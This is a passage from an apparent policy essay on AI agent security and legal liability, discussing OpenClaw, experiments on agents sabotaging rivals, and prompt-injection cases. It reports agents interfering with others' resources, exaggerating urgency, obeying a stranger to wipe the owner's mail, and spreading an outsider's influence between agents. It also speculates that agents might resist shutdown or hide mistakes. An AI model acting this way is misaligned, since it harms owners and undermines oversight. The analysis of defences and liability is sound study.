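| No competition, listed, effect not stated | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No competition, listed, effect stated | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Competition, listed, effect not stated | 6 | 20 | 3 |
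| Competition, listed, effect stated | 18 | 52 | 48 |

The table shows that the same model with the same permissions may never interfere or always interfere, depending on how the framework presents the choice. Framework developers can change that presentation without waiting for a better model. The rates in the table don't describe ordinary work, since few deployers would reward agents for beating one another and also tell them sabotage is an option.

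Newer models also behaved better. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 committed no violations in a combined 100 runs. But each condition had only 10 or 20 runs, and Opus 5.5 may have recognised that it was being tested. When the two models explained why they had declined, they mostly cited harm or fairness, and mentioned whose job it was only about 28% of the time. They might therefore still exceed an assignment when they see no harm in doing so.

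Kanchi then tested two defences in a second simulation, in which the agents handled security incidents. One was a fixed rule that blocked any action on the other agent's resources, and the other was a second model that reviewed each action first. Both stopped every violation. Without them, the other agent missed a deadline it could have met in 15 of 40 runs with Sonnet 4.5 and 14 of 40 with DeepSeek. With either defence, this happened in at most one run. In that remaining case, an agent exaggerated the urgency of its own incident and took a place that the other agent needed. Agents were allowed to set their own urgency levels, so neither defence blocked this. The leaks through code review also came from permitted actions.

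Kanchi also argues that organisations can't tailor permissions to every task, because permissions belong to roles and change slowly, while assignments can change by the hour. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) similarly warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions someone has authorised. But Kanchi doesn't test the claim, and it applies best to rules that people write by hand. The fixed rule in the experiment enforced each agent's assignment automatically, and DelegateGuard issues a new grant for each task.

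But both systems need someone to specify exactly what the task covers. Kanchi gave the agents a deliberately simple division of work, and Tran-Truong and colleagues wrote templates for five familiar jobs. This is realistic for a company whose agents do the same few things every day, but much less so for a personal assistant asked to book a dentist in the morning and sort out the insurance in the afternoon. Nobody has yet shown that software can write a narrow and accurate grant of access for each such request.

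### OpenClaw 2.0 as shipped

Many of OpenClaw's weaknesses have nothing to do with these limits and are what Shapira and colleagues call contingent failures. Version 2.0 has a sandbox, but it is off by default. OpenClaw stores passwords and access keys unencrypted on disk, and it lets several people share a session without file or network isolation between them. Developers have known how to fix problems like these for decades, and NanoClaw, a smaller rival, already runs its agents in isolated containers.

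Default settings matter more now that installation is simpler. In January 2026, one of OpenClaw's maintainers warned that the project was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line. Those people are also the least likely to find and turn on the sandbox setting.

OpenClaw is therefore not secure as shipped, though its developers could change that in a future release. Whether it can be secured at all depends on the job. An agent that files messages using an access token with narrow permissions can be safe enough even if its model treats every email as trustworthy. An agent that reads strangers' messages, holds private records and writes to the outside world without human supervision can't be made safe enough with present methods, even with the sandbox turned on. A regulator could require safer defaults for the first kind of agent, but would have to decide how much risk to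 accept from the second.

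## Who should answer for the harm

In the first case in *Agents of Chaos*, someone other than an agent's owner asked it to delete an email, and the agent wiped the owner's mail setup. The damage was small. Shapira and colleagues published the conversation in detail, so readers can check what each party knew and could have done. They name five candidates for blame (the requester, the owner, the framework developers, the model provider and the agent) and don't choose among them.

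Answering for harm can mean taking the blame, paying compensation, explaining what happened or making sure it doesn't happen again. One party needn't do all of these. Courts decide compensation under rules such as negligence and product liability. But a rule that makes one party pay needs a justification, and the usual justifications conflict.

### How the agent lost its mail

The requester, one of the researchers, emailed the agent a made-up password and asked it to keep the secret. The agent agreed, within limits, but then revealed on the team's chat server that a secret existed. She asked it to delete the email. The agent couldn't delete individual messages, so it listed other options and warned that one, resetting the whole account, "would delete ALL emails, not just one."

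She asked for the reset anyway. The agent kept looking for alternatives, then offered the reset again as the "nuclear" option. She approved it, then approved it again when the agent asked once more, and the owner knew nothing about it.

The owner had to reinstall the mail setup by hand, and the reset also affected the people who had been writing to the agent. The secret email survived in the mailbox at Proton, the email provider. The detailed account by Shapira and colleagues shows that the agent wiped only the setup on its own machine, although they write in their discussion of responsibility that it deleted the "entire mail server".

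Nobody behaved badly in the trial, because the team had agreed to attack the agents. The case would be a better test of responsibility if the same exchange happened in a small firm, where the requester is a client and the owner never agreed to let clients give the agent orders.

### Four grounds for responsibility

People usually answer for what they control. The client in this example gave the order and confirmed it. The owner decided what the agent could do and who could message it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the framework developers gave the agent unrestricted shell access, but according to their own description of the setup, the research team made that choice. The developers controlled the default settings. Moonshot trained the model, and so controlled how readily it gave in to a persistent stranger.

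If control were the only ground for responsibility, operators could avoid liability by failing to control their programs, a warning from the philosopher Matthew Oliver that Kolt (2026) quotes in *Governing AI Agents*. An owner who never looked at the settings would be better off than one who tried to restrict the agent and made a mistake. Responsibility therefore has to cover the control someone could reasonably have kept, as well as the control they used.

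A second ground for responsibility is foreseeability, meaning that people answer for harm they expected or should have expected. The client knew what the reset would do because the agent had told her. The owner could have predicted this kind of event, though not this particular one, since OpenClaw's own security page warns of it. Kolt questions whether the law should require foreseeability when agents behave so unpredictably. This is less of a concern if foreseeing the kind of harm is enough, because people can know that strangers may talk an agent into running a harmful command without knowing which command it will be.

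Even if they were careful, those who gain from a risky activity should bear its losses, rather than people who gained nothing. The owner gets the agent's work and Moonshot sells the use of its model, while the people whose correspondence broke off got nothing from either.

The last ground comes from the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply, whether or not that party was at fault. That party then has a reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it would prevent.

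| Candidate | Control | Foreseeability | Benefit | Ability to prevent the harm cheaply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requester | Gave the order and confirmed it | Knew all the mail would go | Wanted one email gone | Could have changed the password instead |
| Owner | Chose the permissions | Could expect this kind of harm | Gets the agent's work | Could restrict one agent |
| Framework developer | Sets the defaults | Could expect this kind of harm | Charges nothing | Could change the default for every user |
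| Model provider | Trains the model | Could expect this kind of harm | Sells use of the model | Could retrain the model, with uncertain results |
| Agent | Ran the command | Described the loss in advance | None | Has no money to lose |

Three of the four grounds count heavily against the client. The exception is benefit, because she gained little and had no continuing interest in the agent. She should take most of the blame and compensate the owner, even though a better-designed agent would have refused her.

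The harder question is who should answer to the people who lost touch with the agent. I don't think the owner's ignorance of the reset is an excuse. The owner chose to run an agent that took orders from clients and could act on them without asking, and the owner benefited from doing so.

Calabresi's ground gives a different answer when the aim is to prevent the next accident. Suppose that restricting one agent properly takes its owner an hour, and that building a safer default takes the developers 500 hours. If there is only one agent, the owner can prevent the harm with less work. With 10,000 owners, restricting every agent separately takes 10,000 hours, twenty times as long as building the safer default. A safer default would also make the agents less convenient to use, however, and that loss might outweigh the hours saved. So the owner may be the right party to compensate the correspondents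 even if the developers should fix the problem.

### Changing the facts

Suppose the owner asks the agent to compare mail programs, and text planted on a web page gets it to wipe the owner's account. Whoever planted the text deserves the blame, but the owner may never find out who it was. The owner's request was innocent, so any fault on the owner's part lies in the earlier decision to let an agent with that much power read the open web. A company that deploys agents should know about prompt injection by now. A private user who followed a simple installer may not. In that case the developers have more to answer for, because they built the installer and know the danger.

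Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, would still place the final responsibility on the owner. He uses promise theory, which describes systems of independent parts in which no part can make promises on behalf of another. He argues that responsibility lies with the receiver, because the receiver decides whether to accept what it is given. The model provider is therefore responsible for accepting a prompt, the agent's builder for acting on the model's reply, and the owner for using the agent at all.

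This helps identify who could have refused, but it works less well for assigning blame, because the person who plants a malicious instruction acts before everyone else and is still the main wrongdoer. It also assumes that the receiver can tell what it is accepting, which a model can't reliably do. Burgess allows evidence of negligent policies to shift some of the blame away from the owner.

A related case in the trial shows how quickly the number of owners involved can grow. An outsider got one agent to keep a link to a document that the outsider could keep editing. The agent then shared the link, unprompted, with a second agent, which extended the outsider's influence to that agent too. Even if the second agent's owner was careful about strangers, they might still have had no reason to distrust a message from a colleague's agent.

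A company that sells a framework can include the expected cost of accidents in its price. OpenClaw is free, so its developers can't do this. The argument that developers should answer for harm because they benefit from the framework is also weak when they are volunteers. The argument that they should answer because they can easily prevent harm is just as strong, since a volunteer's change to a default setting protects as many people as an employee's.

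Kolt proposes judging each party by its ability to prevent harm and its resources to remedy it. A large company that sells a framework usually has both. Volunteers can fix a default setting in an afternoon but may have no money to pay for a lost database. It would make sense to expect them to provide safer defaults, but not to compensate every victim. OpenClaw is a mixed case because it has OpenAI's backing.

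Free software also comes with terms of use, and Burgess holds that such terms make the user responsible for safe use, except where there are serious bugs. At most, the terms settle responsibility between the developer and the user, because the gym customer who lost a place on the waiting list never accepted them.

Finally, suppose two firms' agents cause a loss by reacting to each other. One firm's agent questions an invoice, the supplier's agent responds by suspending the account, and the first agent cancels the remaining orders. Each owner may have allowed every step its own agent took, and neither could see the other's instructions. Both chose to let an agent act on messages from outside the firm, so sharing the loss seems fair unless the records show that one was much more careless.

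Those records matter because an exchange between agents can look more independent than it is. Before Shapira and colleagues deliberately set up their nine-day conversation between agents, another seemed to have happened by accident. The owner panicked and shut down one of the agents. It later turned out that a person had been stepping in every few messages to prompt the agents to continue.

### Too many people to blame, nobody to blame, and the wrong person to blame

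In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum later applied the idea to computing. The mail case is an example because four human parties each contributed something. Companies may even create the problem deliberately by the way they organise AI supply chains, according to research that Kolt cites.

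Better records help when many parties contribute to a harm. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records that would let an auditor determine whose conduct caused an incident. Such records would have shown immediately whether a person was prompting the agents in the accidental conversation. How much each contributor should pay would still depend on which ground of responsibility one accepts.

A responsibility gap is a different problem, in which nobody meets the conditions for responsibility. Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004. According to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), he argued that manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products but cannot control how a machine that learns behaves, so society must either ban the machine or accept that nobody is responsible for what it does. If Matthias is right, this is a direct argument for restricting agents.

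Later writers divided the gap into four, which *AUDITA* lists. Roughly, a culpability gap means that nobody deserves blame; a moral accountability gap, that the people involved can't explain the action to those it affected; a public accountability gap, that the public can't get an explanation from an institution; and an active responsibility gap, that the people who could prevent harm don't recognise a duty to do so. One can exist without the others. For example, a company may be able to explain exactly why its agent deleted a file even though nobody was at fault.

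Some philosophers deny that the gap is a serious problem. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) calls them deflationists and says they believe existing institutions can handle any remaining uncertainty. Others accept that the gap exists and try to fill it. Goetze, for example, argues that people can take on vicarious responsibility for a machine because they are morally entangled with what it does.

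The mail case supports the deflationists. Shapira and colleagues write that agents' behaviour can lead to outcomes "for which no single human actor can reasonably claim responsibility", but this is a fairly easy case of many hands, because one person knew the consequences and approved them, and another had left the agent open to her orders.

The case of the two firms with the invoice comes closer to a real gap in responsibility, because both might have taken every reasonable precaution. Neither would then deserve blame, but a court or an insurer could still make them share the loss because both benefited from using agents. Matthias's choice between a ban and a gap therefore leaves out the possibility of compensating victims when nobody deserves punishment. That won't satisfy people who want to see someone punished, and they may blame whoever was closest to the harm.

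A human operator with little control over an automated system can take the blame when it causes harm, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

*Agentic Explainability at Scale* (Elsayed and Jones, 2026) draws on interviews with ten specialists in AI governance and a survey of 370 executives. It reports that regulators want deployers to be responsible for their agents, but the specialists say deployers struggle to oversee every agent and decision. Some companies have thousands of agents, many built by employees without technical training. One interviewee in healthcare described how an agent built by someone with access to patient records could reveal them to a colleague without access. Elsayed and Jones work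 for Credo AI, which sells governance software, and ten interviews can't show how common these problems are.

If the company encouraged staff to build agents and let each agent inherit its maker's full access, the employee who built that agent had little control over the most dangerous part of the design. Someone whose job is to approve hundreds of commands an hour also has little control. The owner in the mail case, however, is not a moral crumple zone, because he could have restricted the agent before anyone wrote to it. Before blaming the nearest person, an investigator should find out what that person could see, what they could have stopped and how much time they had.

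### Why an agent is not like an employee

When one person delegates a task to another, economists call the first the principal and the second the agent, and they study the problems that arise when the two have different information or goals. The law of agency sets out what agents owe their principals. Kolt draws ideas from both fields to analyse AI agents, but does not treat agency law as already applying to them. In American law, an agent must be a person or an organisation that can hold rights and owe duties, and a program is neither.

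Kolt identifies four familiar problems, starting with information. A human agent must tell the principal about important facts, but it is unclear what an AI agent knows or should know. In the mail case, the owner heard nothing until the setup was gone. Authority is also hard to define. If a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website, the user hasn't said which products it may sell or what it may tell customers. The law expects a human agent to interpret such an order reasonably and sometimes to ask the principal what it means. The mail agent asked the wrong person for confirmation.

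The third problem is loyalty. A human agent must act for the principal's benefit and may not help an opposing party in the same business. The mail agent put a stranger's secret ahead of its owner's mail without gaining anything. The last problem is delegation, since an AI agent can create or recruit other agents. Human agents may normally appoint a helper only if they reasonably believe the principal consents, or in an emergency when they can't reach the principal.

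Principals control human agents with incentives, monitoring and sanctions. Kolt argues that all three work badly on AI agents. A bonus can't motivate a program that has no use for money, and it wouldn't fix the incompetence that is often the trouble. Monitoring takes a lot of effort when agents act faster than people can follow, and it defeats part of the purpose of delegating. Other AI systems can do some of the monitoring, but they may fail in the same ways. Sanctions work badly because a program doesn't fear prison, a fine or a bad reputation.

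*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (DeBardeleben, 2026) explains why the loss of sanctions matters even if someone else answers for the harm afterwards. A scientist tempted to loosen a check so that a failed simulation looks successful knows that doing so could end their career, and this knowledge affects the decision. If an agent does the same thing, the consequences fall on the people and institutions around it. Engineers can retrain the agent or shut it down, but that prospect gives the agent no personal reason to hold back.

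DeBardeleben separates predicting a consequence from bearing it, and the mail case illustrates the difference. The agent clearly warned about the reset but ran the command anyway. A rule that only the owner could approve a reset would have saved the mail, but more foresight would not have.

One reply is that an agent, like an autopilot, doesn't need to fear punishment as long as its deployer is liable. DeBardeleben thinks this is partly right, but only if the threat of liability leads the deployer to install controls before the agent acts. Otherwise, liability mainly determines who pays after the damage. I find this account of what liability has to achieve persuasive. It doesn't show that agents are less reliable than people, and DeBardeleben doesn't claim that they are. Retraining also has an advantage over punishment, because one correction can change every copy of a model.

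*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) criticises this kind of analysis for relying on the common law, the tradition of England and the United States, and leaving out civil law, religious law and other systems. This limits the use of Kolt's legal rules elsewhere. His point about incentives still holds in any legal system, because fines don't deter a program.

### Holding the agent itself responsible

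Some legal scholars have considered making AI agents directly accountable, at least under certain conditions. One version would make an agent a legal person, like a company, with its own assets to pay damages. Burgess imagines a gradual change in which people treat an agent first as an artefact, then as a minor and only later as a responsible individual. He thinks this may be the practical course once agents have parts from so many suppliers that nobody can trace a decision to a human.

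The attraction of holding the agent itself liable is that a victim would always have someone to sue. The correspondents in the mail case wouldn't have to work out how much the client, the owner, the developers and Moonshot each contributed to the harm. That agents aren't human isn't a decisive objection, because companies aren't human either and courts regularly order them to pay damages.

A company, however, has directors and employees who can lose their jobs, and owners who can lose their investment. An agent would have only the money somebody gave it. If the law required its owner to provide enough to cover any likely damage, that money would serve as compulsory insurance, which the owner could buy without creating a new legal person. If the law required less, the victim would bear the difference. An agent with $10,000 that destroyed records worth $100,000 would leave $90,000 unpaid, and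 its owner could then start another agent.

Granting AI agents personhood could let people avoid responsibility for harm. People would make the decisions and collect the benefits, while the blame went to something that could neither pay nor suffer. Long before language models existed, Nissenbaum warned that people could use computers as scapegoats. DeBardeleben similarly objects to describing the Hugging Face intrusion as the work of a model that "went rogue", because OpenAI had chosen both the task and the safeguards.

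Kolt and DeBardeleben both think it could backfire if developers tried to solve the problem by giving agents something to lose. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its owner, and one that valued its own survival might resist being shut down or hide its mistakes.

It is also difficult to decide which agent to sue. An owner can copy an agent, replace its model or rewrite its memory, and an OpenClaw agent can edit its own instructions. After a few such changes, a court would have trouble telling whether the defendant was still the agent that did the damage.

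A more modest proposal, Law-Following AI, would give agents duties without excusing their makers from responsibility. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* describes it as designing agents to refuse illegal actions even when their principals order those actions. Shapira and colleagues object that whether an action is allowed often depends on who is asking, which current agents can't reliably establish. For example, a command to delete all of an owner's email is permissible from the owner but not from a stranger.

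The trial produced one attempt to hold an agent responsible. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, another agent put the mail agent on its "arrests" list for credential theft, accusing it of deleting the password without authorisation. But the password's owner had asked three times for it to be deleted, and the password was still in the mailbox.

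## How liability law would divide the loss

No country recognizes AI agents as legal persons, so a victim seeking compensation has to sue a human or a company. Courts have barely begun to decide which one. Solicitors Journal's *Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss* found no judgment that directly addresses the question and predicts that judges in common-law countries will work out the rules case by case.

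Suppose a bookkeeping firm gives an agent shell access to the computer that holds its clients' records. The agent misreads a routine instruction and deletes the records, and the clients lose $400,000 in penalties and the cost of rebuilding their accounts. They could argue that the firm was careless, that it should pay even if it wasn't, that somebody supplied a defective product, or that the firm is responsible for the agent's actions as it would be for an employee's.

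### Negligence and the price of a sandbox

Negligence is the most likely claim in England, the United States and Singapore if no contract settles the matter. The clients must show that the firm owed them a duty of care, that it took less care than a reasonable firm would have, and that this caused them a provable loss that isn't too remote. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper from a Singapore government body, draws on a working group of more than twenty people from the country's legal community. Most members thought contract and negligence law could deal with many cases involving agents, though the law might need adapting.

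A firm clearly owes a duty to clients who trust it with their records. Strangers have a weaker claim, particularly if they lost only money or an opportunity. English and American courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, because one mistake can cost an almost unlimited number of people money. The gym customer who lost a place on a waiting list would struggle even to show a loss the law recognises.

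The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea of reasonable care as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose from its moorings. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution for which

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm, and L is the size of the loss. Few precautions remove a risk entirely, so P should be the amount by which the precaution lowers that probability.

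A sandbox would cost the bookkeeping firm $2,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of the $400,000 loss from 4% to 1%. The clients' expected loss would fall from $16,000 a year to $4,000. The firm is negligent if it does without the sandbox, because spending $2,000 would reduce the expected loss by $12,000.

Nobody can measure these probabilities well yet, because the published incident counts don't show how many agents were running. But the firm doesn't need an exact figure, since the sandbox is worth its price if it lowers the yearly chance of the loss by more than half a percentage point. Solicitors Journal asks what reasonable care can mean when a deployer can't predict what its system will do. Here the firm could have checked which files the agent could reach, even though it couldn't predict which command the agent would run.

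The clients must also show that the sandbox would probably have prevented their loss. In the example it prevents three in four such losses, so they would probably succeed on this point. If it had cut the chance of a loss only to 2.5%, it would still have saved $6,000 a year, three times its cost, but it would have prevented fewer than four losses in ten. The firm would have been negligent, but clients with only these statistics would probably still lose. Logs of how the agent reached the records could settle the question either way.

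The sandbox could cost less in total if the framework developer turned it on for everyone. Each firm now installs and tests it separately, which accounts for much of the $2,000. Suppose a safe default costs the developer $500,000 to build and each firm $200 a year in lost convenience. For 1,000 such firms, the first year costs $700,000 instead of $2 million, and expected losses fall by $12 million.

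The default would also protect the clients of smaller firms. If a firm's clients could lose only $20,000, a sandbox would save them an average of $600 a year, so the firm would not be negligent for refusing to spend $2,000 on it. If the same sandbox cost $200, it would be worth having. Every small firm could therefore meet the standard of reasonable care without a sandbox, while the developer, who could protect all their clients at once, failed to meet it.

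This does not excuse the larger firm, because the harm the sandbox would have prevented still justified its $2,000 cost. A court could find both the firm and the developer negligent and divide the loss between them. The firm would have a much weaker defence if the developer had shipped the sandbox switched on and the firm had turned it off.

The clients would have most difficulty showing that the developer owed them a duty of care, since they never dealt with the developer. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a non-binding statement on how the private law of England and Wales applies to harm from AI. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* summarises the statement as saying that developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for downstream harm they couldn't foresee. Pinsent Masons' *AI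 developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the panel's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. These conclusions are compatible, because a company that trains a model can't foresee every use of it, but anyone who writes software to run commands unattended can foresee that some of them will be destructive. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, still sees important gaps in liability, especially for model developers.

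### Inferring fault from the accident

Even a good negligence claim can fail for lack of evidence. The Singapore group warned that cost, time and trade secrecy may keep a claimant from establishing the full facts, and thought this would be hardest for consumers.

Anat Lior, an assistant professor of law at Drexel University, argues that courts don't always need to examine how an AI system works. She told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that if an autonomous vehicle runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer fault from the circumstances alone. Common-law judges have long allowed similar inferences about falling barrels and surgical sponges left inside patients. The deletion of a whole archive during routine bookkeeping would be a good candidate for the same inference, because it doesn't normally happen when people take care.

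The inference of carelessness works best when one defendant controlled whatever caused the damage. A carmaker may supply both the vehicle and the software that drives it, whereas the bookkeeping agent combines one organisation's model, another's framework and the firm's own permissions. The deletion suggests that somebody was careless without showing who. Lior thinks that the leading AI laboratories are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, and that companies which host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. In the bookkeeping case, the firm chose to expose the records.

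A legislature could go further and presume the deployer was at fault unless it proves otherwise. The deployer sets the permissions and usually has the best access to the logs, so it can disprove fault more easily than a victim can prove it. IMDA lists evidential presumptions among the measures that need more study.

### Liability without fault

Under strict liability the clients would need to prove only that the agent caused their loss. The common law already has a few rules of this kind, but they fit agents badly. In *Rylands v Fletcher*, decided in the 1860s, English judges held a landowner liable for the escape of reservoir water he had brought onto his land. The rule covers unusual uses of land and things likely to cause harm if they escape. Running office software is not an unusual use of an office, and a deletion command doesn't escape across a property boundary as water does.

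The law on animals is a closer comparison. The keeper of a wild animal is strictly liable for the harm it does, while the owner of a domesticated one usually pays only if he was at fault or knew it was dangerous. Solicitors Journal describes an analogy in which predictable, low-risk tools are like pets, and highly autonomous agents with broad permissions are closer to wild animals. The analogy rightly gives weight to permissions. Unlike a wild animal, though, an agent changes category when its owner removes its shell access.

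Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts probably won't hold AI makers strictly liable as the law stands, at least where judges consider the technology useful to society. Strict liability applies to abnormally dangerous activities, and courts have traditionally identified these by considering how dangerous an activity is, how common it is and what it is worth to the community. They therefore apply it to blasting with explosives but not to driving. Without strict liability, plaintiffs would have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, which is harder while the norms for these are still emerging. Calo adds that negligence law can still push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security.

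The choice of rule affects the bookkeeping firm's precautions less than one might expect. The table is based on the assumption that if a court finds the firm careless, it will make the firm pay for every such loss.

| Rule | Sandbox | Firm's expected yearly cost | Clients' uncompensated expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | No | $16,000 | $0 |
| Negligence | Yes | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Strict liability | No | $16,000 | $0 |
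| Strict liability | Yes | $6,000 | $0 |

Either way, the firm saves money by buying the sandbox. Under strict liability, a careful firm and a careless one owe the same after an accident, but the careful firm has fewer accidents and pays $10,000 a year less. This answers the objection, reported in Solicitors Journal, that strict liability treats careful and careless parties alike.

Negligence and strict liability differ in who bears the 1% risk that remains after the firm buys the sandbox. Suppose the agent saves the firm $5,000 a year in labour. Under negligence, the firm pays $2,000 for the sandbox and keeps the agent because it comes out $3,000 ahead, even though its clients bear another $4,000 in expected losses. Under strict liability, the firm would bear both costs, $6,000 in total, and would stop using the agent. Courts applying negligence mostly ask how carefully a firm used an agent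 and seldom whether it should have used one at all. Strict liability can therefore lead firms to drop agents that aren't worth their risk without a regulator having to identify them, so it is a partial substitute for a ban.

Liability can also lead firms to give up agents that are worth keeping. If getting their accounts sooner is worth $2,000 to the clients, the agent's total benefit is $7,000, which exceeds its cost. A firm that can't charge for the faster service would still give the agent up. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, argues that AI mostly fits traditional liability law. According to the summary in The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, he finds distinctive problems only with complex systems and systems that benefit third parties, and recommends targeted refinements.

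Soon after the Hugging Face intrusion, a post on the forum LessWrong, *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, proposed a much broader rule, under which any person or company running a model would be liable for its actions as if they were their own. Its main argument is that no-fault liability makes companies spend money on preventing harm, whereas a fault rule encourages them to adopt procedures that make them look blameless. The proposal also covers criminal liability, which drew most of the criticism. One commenter accepted that a dog's owner should pay for a bite victim's stitches but called it deranged to treat the owner as having bitten the victim.

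Another commenter made perhaps the best argument for the civil version. Under negligence, a company that tests its model and finds a danger has created evidence against itself, so it may prefer not to test. If it must pay for harm regardless of fault, it has good reason to test. The usual reply is that failing to test can itself be negligent. That works where testing standards are established, but standards for agents are still unsettled.

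A weakness of the proposal is that it places liability on the organisation that runs the model, which for most commercial models is the provider. The provider would then pay for losses caused by the bookkeeping firm's lack of a sandbox, and the firm would have little reason to buy one. IMDA's group also raised this moral hazard, along with the fear of liability without clear limits. A rule could reduce the hazard by making the deployer strictly liable to outsiders and letting it recover a share of the damages from any supplier who was at fault.

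### Tiers, logs and capital charges

A paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning combines strict liability with rules borrowed from banking. In *Liability Frameworks for Agentic AI Systems*, Osmond, of Queen Mary University of London, starts from a safety audit of OpenClaw that found misunderstood intentions, susceptibility to prompt injection and failures that set off further failures. He argues that product liability and negligence can't deal with these adequately and proposes four measures:

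- a classification of agents into tiers, with strict liability for those of high capability;
- compulsory logs and audits of an agent's trajectory, meaning the sequence of steps it took;
- capital charges modelled on Basel III and IV, the international standards under which banks must hold more capital when their assets are riskier;
- a safe harbour, or protection from some liability, for deployers who adopt constitutional AI governance, which means governing a system by a written set of principles.

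The logs would be useful under any liability rule, since claimants who must prove negligence need them even more than those who don't have to prove fault. The tiers are harder to design. A highly capable model that can only access email can do less damage than a weak one with administrator rights, so tiers based on capability alone would single out the wrong agents. Permissions would be a better basis, though deployers can change them quickly.

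Capital charges would make a deployer set money aside before anything went wrong. Banking regulators can base theirs on decades of loan default records, but nobody has comparable records for agents. For the bookkeeping firm, a reserve could reasonably be $16,000, the expected yearly loss without a sandbox, or $400,000, the full amount at stake. The smaller reserve would not cover a single accident, and the larger one would stop most small firms from using an agent.

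The safe harbour partly undoes the strict liability, because a court would again have to examine whether the deployer had followed the right procedure, an inquiry that supporters of no-fault liability want to avoid. Written principles also don't stop a model from obeying an instruction planted in an email. A safe harbour for deployers who use sandboxes and keep backups out of the agent's reach would reward measures that limit the damage whatever the model does. *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, also considers immunity in exchange for safeguards.

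### Defective products in the European Union

The European Union already has a form of strict liability, but only for defective products. A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The 1985 directive left it unclear whether software was a product. The new Product Liability Directive includes software and AI systems. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. Agents already on the market by then fall under the old rules.

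A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect. For an agent, courts will have to decide whether people are entitled to expect resistance to prompt injection when no developer can guarantee it. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but that defence won't help here because the weakness is well known. The new directive also lets courts order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. They can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely.

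The directive covers injury, property damage and the loss of data that people don't use for work, as *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) explains. The directive would not cover Hennis's example of a sales team's agent that wrongly merges two customer records and erases a customer's history. Nor would it cover the bookkeeping clients' business records, or the databases at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. A bookkeeping client who had stored family photographs in the same folder could claim for losing them. Only human beings can claim, so Hugging Face could not, and OpenAI had probably not placed its test agents on the market in any case.

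The directive exempts open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under its preamble, supply by a non-profit doesn't in principle count as commercial, but supply in return for a price does, and so does supply in return for personal data used for most purposes other than improving the software. OpenClaw is free and comes from a non-profit foundation, so it probably qualifies, although a claimant could argue that OpenAI's money and the ten paid staff make the activity commercial. A company that builds a paid product on OpenClaw would be liable as the manufacturer of that product, including for defects in OpenClaw itself.

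The exemption protects volunteers, but it also frees whoever controls the default settings from product liability for those settings. Some of the liability may shift to people who adapt the software. According to Hennis, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. It is unclear whether adding a skill is a substantial modification, or how the rule applies when an agent rewrites its own instructions.

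In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to cover claims based on fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's output. Businesses that lose work data needed this help most, because the Product Liability Directive excludes them and they must rely on national negligence law.

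The incidents of summer 2026 revived the idea. In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance non-profit, says that members of the European Parliament including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss have pointed to gaps in the law. One of their concerns is harm from companies' experiments before a product reaches the market. Henna Virkkunen, who leads technology policy at the Commission, has repeatedly said that the existing AI Act is enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. The act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but these fines don't compensate victims.

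### Employees, tools and the defence of autonomy

Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for the wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The bookkeeping clients would not have to show that the firm had been careless, but they would have to show that an employee committed a wrong. An AI agent can't commit one in law because it isn't a person. The UK taskforce considered the doctrine difficult to apply directly to AI. The clients could still rely on it if a human employee used the agent carelessly at work.

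Some duties, such as a hospital's duty to its patients, are non-delegable, which means they stay with a party no matter who does the work. The taskforce expanded its discussion of these duties in its final statement, according to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026). If a hospital breaches such a duty when using an AI agent, the breach is the hospital's own, so the patient doesn't need to argue that the agent should be treated as an employee.

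Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* describes a July 2024 California ruling that let a discrimination claim proceed against Workday, which supplies software for screening job applicants. Li reads the ruling as treating the software as the employer's agent. Both potential defendants were companies, so the ruling leaves open what happens when no company in the chain has done anything wrong.

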